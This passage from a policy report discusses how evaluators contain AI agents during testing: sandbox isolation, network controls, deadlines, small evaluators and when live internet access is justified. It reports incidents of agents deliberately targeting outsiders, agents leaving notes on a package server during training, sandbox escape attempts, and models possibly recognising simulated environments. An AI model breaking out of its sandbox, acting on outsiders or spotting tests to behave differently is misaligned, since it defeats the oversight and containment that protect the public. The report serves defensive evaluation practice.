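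AISI's 2025 guidance is the most specific about who decides, yet the July 2026 incident happened almost a year after AISI published it. Naming the right people does little if nobody asks them to decide again when the models change. The hazard had also changed, from agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, which AISI described as its main concern in 2025, to agents deliberately targeting outsiders in July 2026.

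OpenAI's plans go furthest in having the network itself enforce the rule. The company wants technical controls to stop a run or a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. It also intends to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Its review of third-party testing, announced in August, also covers requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

The international network's document is less useful for this choice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it on 23 July as the network's first best-practice guidance, five days before the alert about AISI's own agents. For questions specific to agents, such as how to configure a sandbox, the document refers readers to METR's example protocol and to NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

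The network drew on NIST AI 800-2 for three design principles: results should allow meaningful comparisons, test conditions should reflect real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles cover the quality and cost of the measurement but not harm to outsiders, so an evaluator who applied only them could easily conclude that live access was best.

As of early December 2026, Irregular does not appear to have published its promised white paper. The paper could be important because Irregular intends it to cover standards for internet access, which the company defends more firmly than most, arguing that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers rely on the internet. But the scenario behind Irregular's own incidents is weak evidence for that need. The agent played a malicious employee trying to reach a company database, and its instructions already gave the target's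 internal addresses. An imitation of the target company's public website could have supplied the material for reconnaissance.

Government guidance is mostly voluntary. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) describes advice led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency as the federal government's most detailed on securing sandboxes during model tests. Australia has its own publication, *Securing AI testing environments*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to impose requirements, but hopes that shared practices could later inform formal standards.

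Developers have more leverage over outside testers. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its practices, and it could presumably withhold a model from any that refused.

### Small evaluators and short deadlines

The eight-step procedure takes less work for simpler tests. If a model answers multiple-choice questions and has no tools, the list in step two is nearly empty and there is little left to do. A team of five may find eight steps excessive, even if they seem reasonable for a company with a security department. The international network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources have to prioritise, but does not say what they should put first.

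For small teams that test agents, isolation is probably the most affordable protection, because it doesn't require people to watch runs at night. These teams also don't have to build the sandbox themselves, because AISI gives away software for simple containers, larger groups of containers, and virtual machines with stronger isolation. AISI has helped METR and Apollo Research adopt it. According to AISI, Apollo dropped its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that would have taken it months to build, including secure sandboxes for agents.

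A flaw in shared software can expose many evaluators at once. The software also doesn't supply the substitutes. A small team is unlikely to spend 80 person-days imitating a cloud company, so a public institute would probably have to build the imitation and lend it out. The institute would need to keep the details private and change them regularly, or models might learn to recognise the imitation.

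Recovering from an incident can take far more time and money than preventing one. AISI had several teams working on its security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and still needed about two months to resume most evaluations. A small evaluator might lose its customers in that time.

Deadlines are a harder problem. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours before a model's release to run at least thousands of simulations. The 60 hours of runs in the examples above would not fit into 48 hours. In 72 hours, they would leave 12 for everything else, which isn't much time for the model's trial attack on the sandbox that Anthropic wants done "at length".

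Evaluators can build and test the environment before they receive the new model, but they need the model itself to test whether it can break out. The developer, which has the model earlier, could run the escape attempts on a copy of the evaluator's sandbox. The evaluator would still need to confirm that the copy matched the original.

In the example, halving the 200 runs would also free 30 hours and halve the exposure. At a success rate of 30 percent, the margin of error would grow from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which would not change the conclusion if the threshold is 50 percent. AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops testing where the estimates are already precise enough.

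If there still isn't enough time, the developer can postpone the release. Skipping the checks could be risky even though incidents are rare. Irregular found them in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but at a rate of exactly one in 10,000, an evaluator that runs 5,000 simulations per model would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one incident with each model.

### Risk that moves elsewhere

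Strict rules for evaluations could push risky work into areas with weaker rules, such as training, much as a smaller chemical tank can mean more deliveries by road. The agents that left the first notes on OpenAI's package server were in training runs, so a rule that covered only evaluations would not have applied to them. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as well as its cyber evaluations, and plans to extend its guidance beyond evaluations. Rules should depend on what the agent can do and reach, whatever the purpose of the run.

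Developers might also respond by running more tests themselves if outside evaluators can't meet their conditions. Fewer groups would then handle dangerous configurations, but outsiders would lose a way to check the results. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix of access types and risks for third-party evaluators (RUSI, 2026). The matrix covers the evaluator's access to the model, while the procedure here covers the agent's access to the world. The two are easy to confuse in negotiations, and an evaluator can reasonably ask for more access to the model while accepting less access to the world for the agent.

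The conditions developers set don't apply to models that anyone can download. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can test such a model while it is connected to the internet, and neither strict nor loose rules for official evaluators would prevent this. Free sandboxes and ready-made substitutes might help more, because they make safe testing easier.

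### Questions that only live access can answer

Some questions can't be answered using a substitute for the real environment. A company may keep its fraud checks secret and refuse to take part, or a simulation of how a large online community reacts to a deceptive agent may be too crude to trust. The evaluator then has to decide whether the answer is worth the risk to people who haven't agreed to it, and for many questions it won't be.

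If it is, the test should be much smaller than an ordinary evaluation. The evaluator can have a person approve every action that leaves the environment, and can keep the misuse filters on unless the question requires switching them off. Ten runs with 200 outside actions each would need 2,000 approvals, or about 33 hours at a minute each, which is manageable for ten runs but not for thousands. The reviewers would need breaks and some planted bad requests, since people who approve hundreds of harmless actions in a row tend to stop reading them.

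Exploratory testing is the hardest case, because nobody can build a substitute for behaviour they haven't imagined. Developers can look for surprises in the ordinary use of released models, where the safeguards are on, and reproduce them in simulation. But they would miss anything that happens only with the safeguards off or in models stronger than any released. An evaluator who wants to search for such behaviour on live systems should find companies and volunteers willing to take part, and if none are willing, leave the question unanswered for now.
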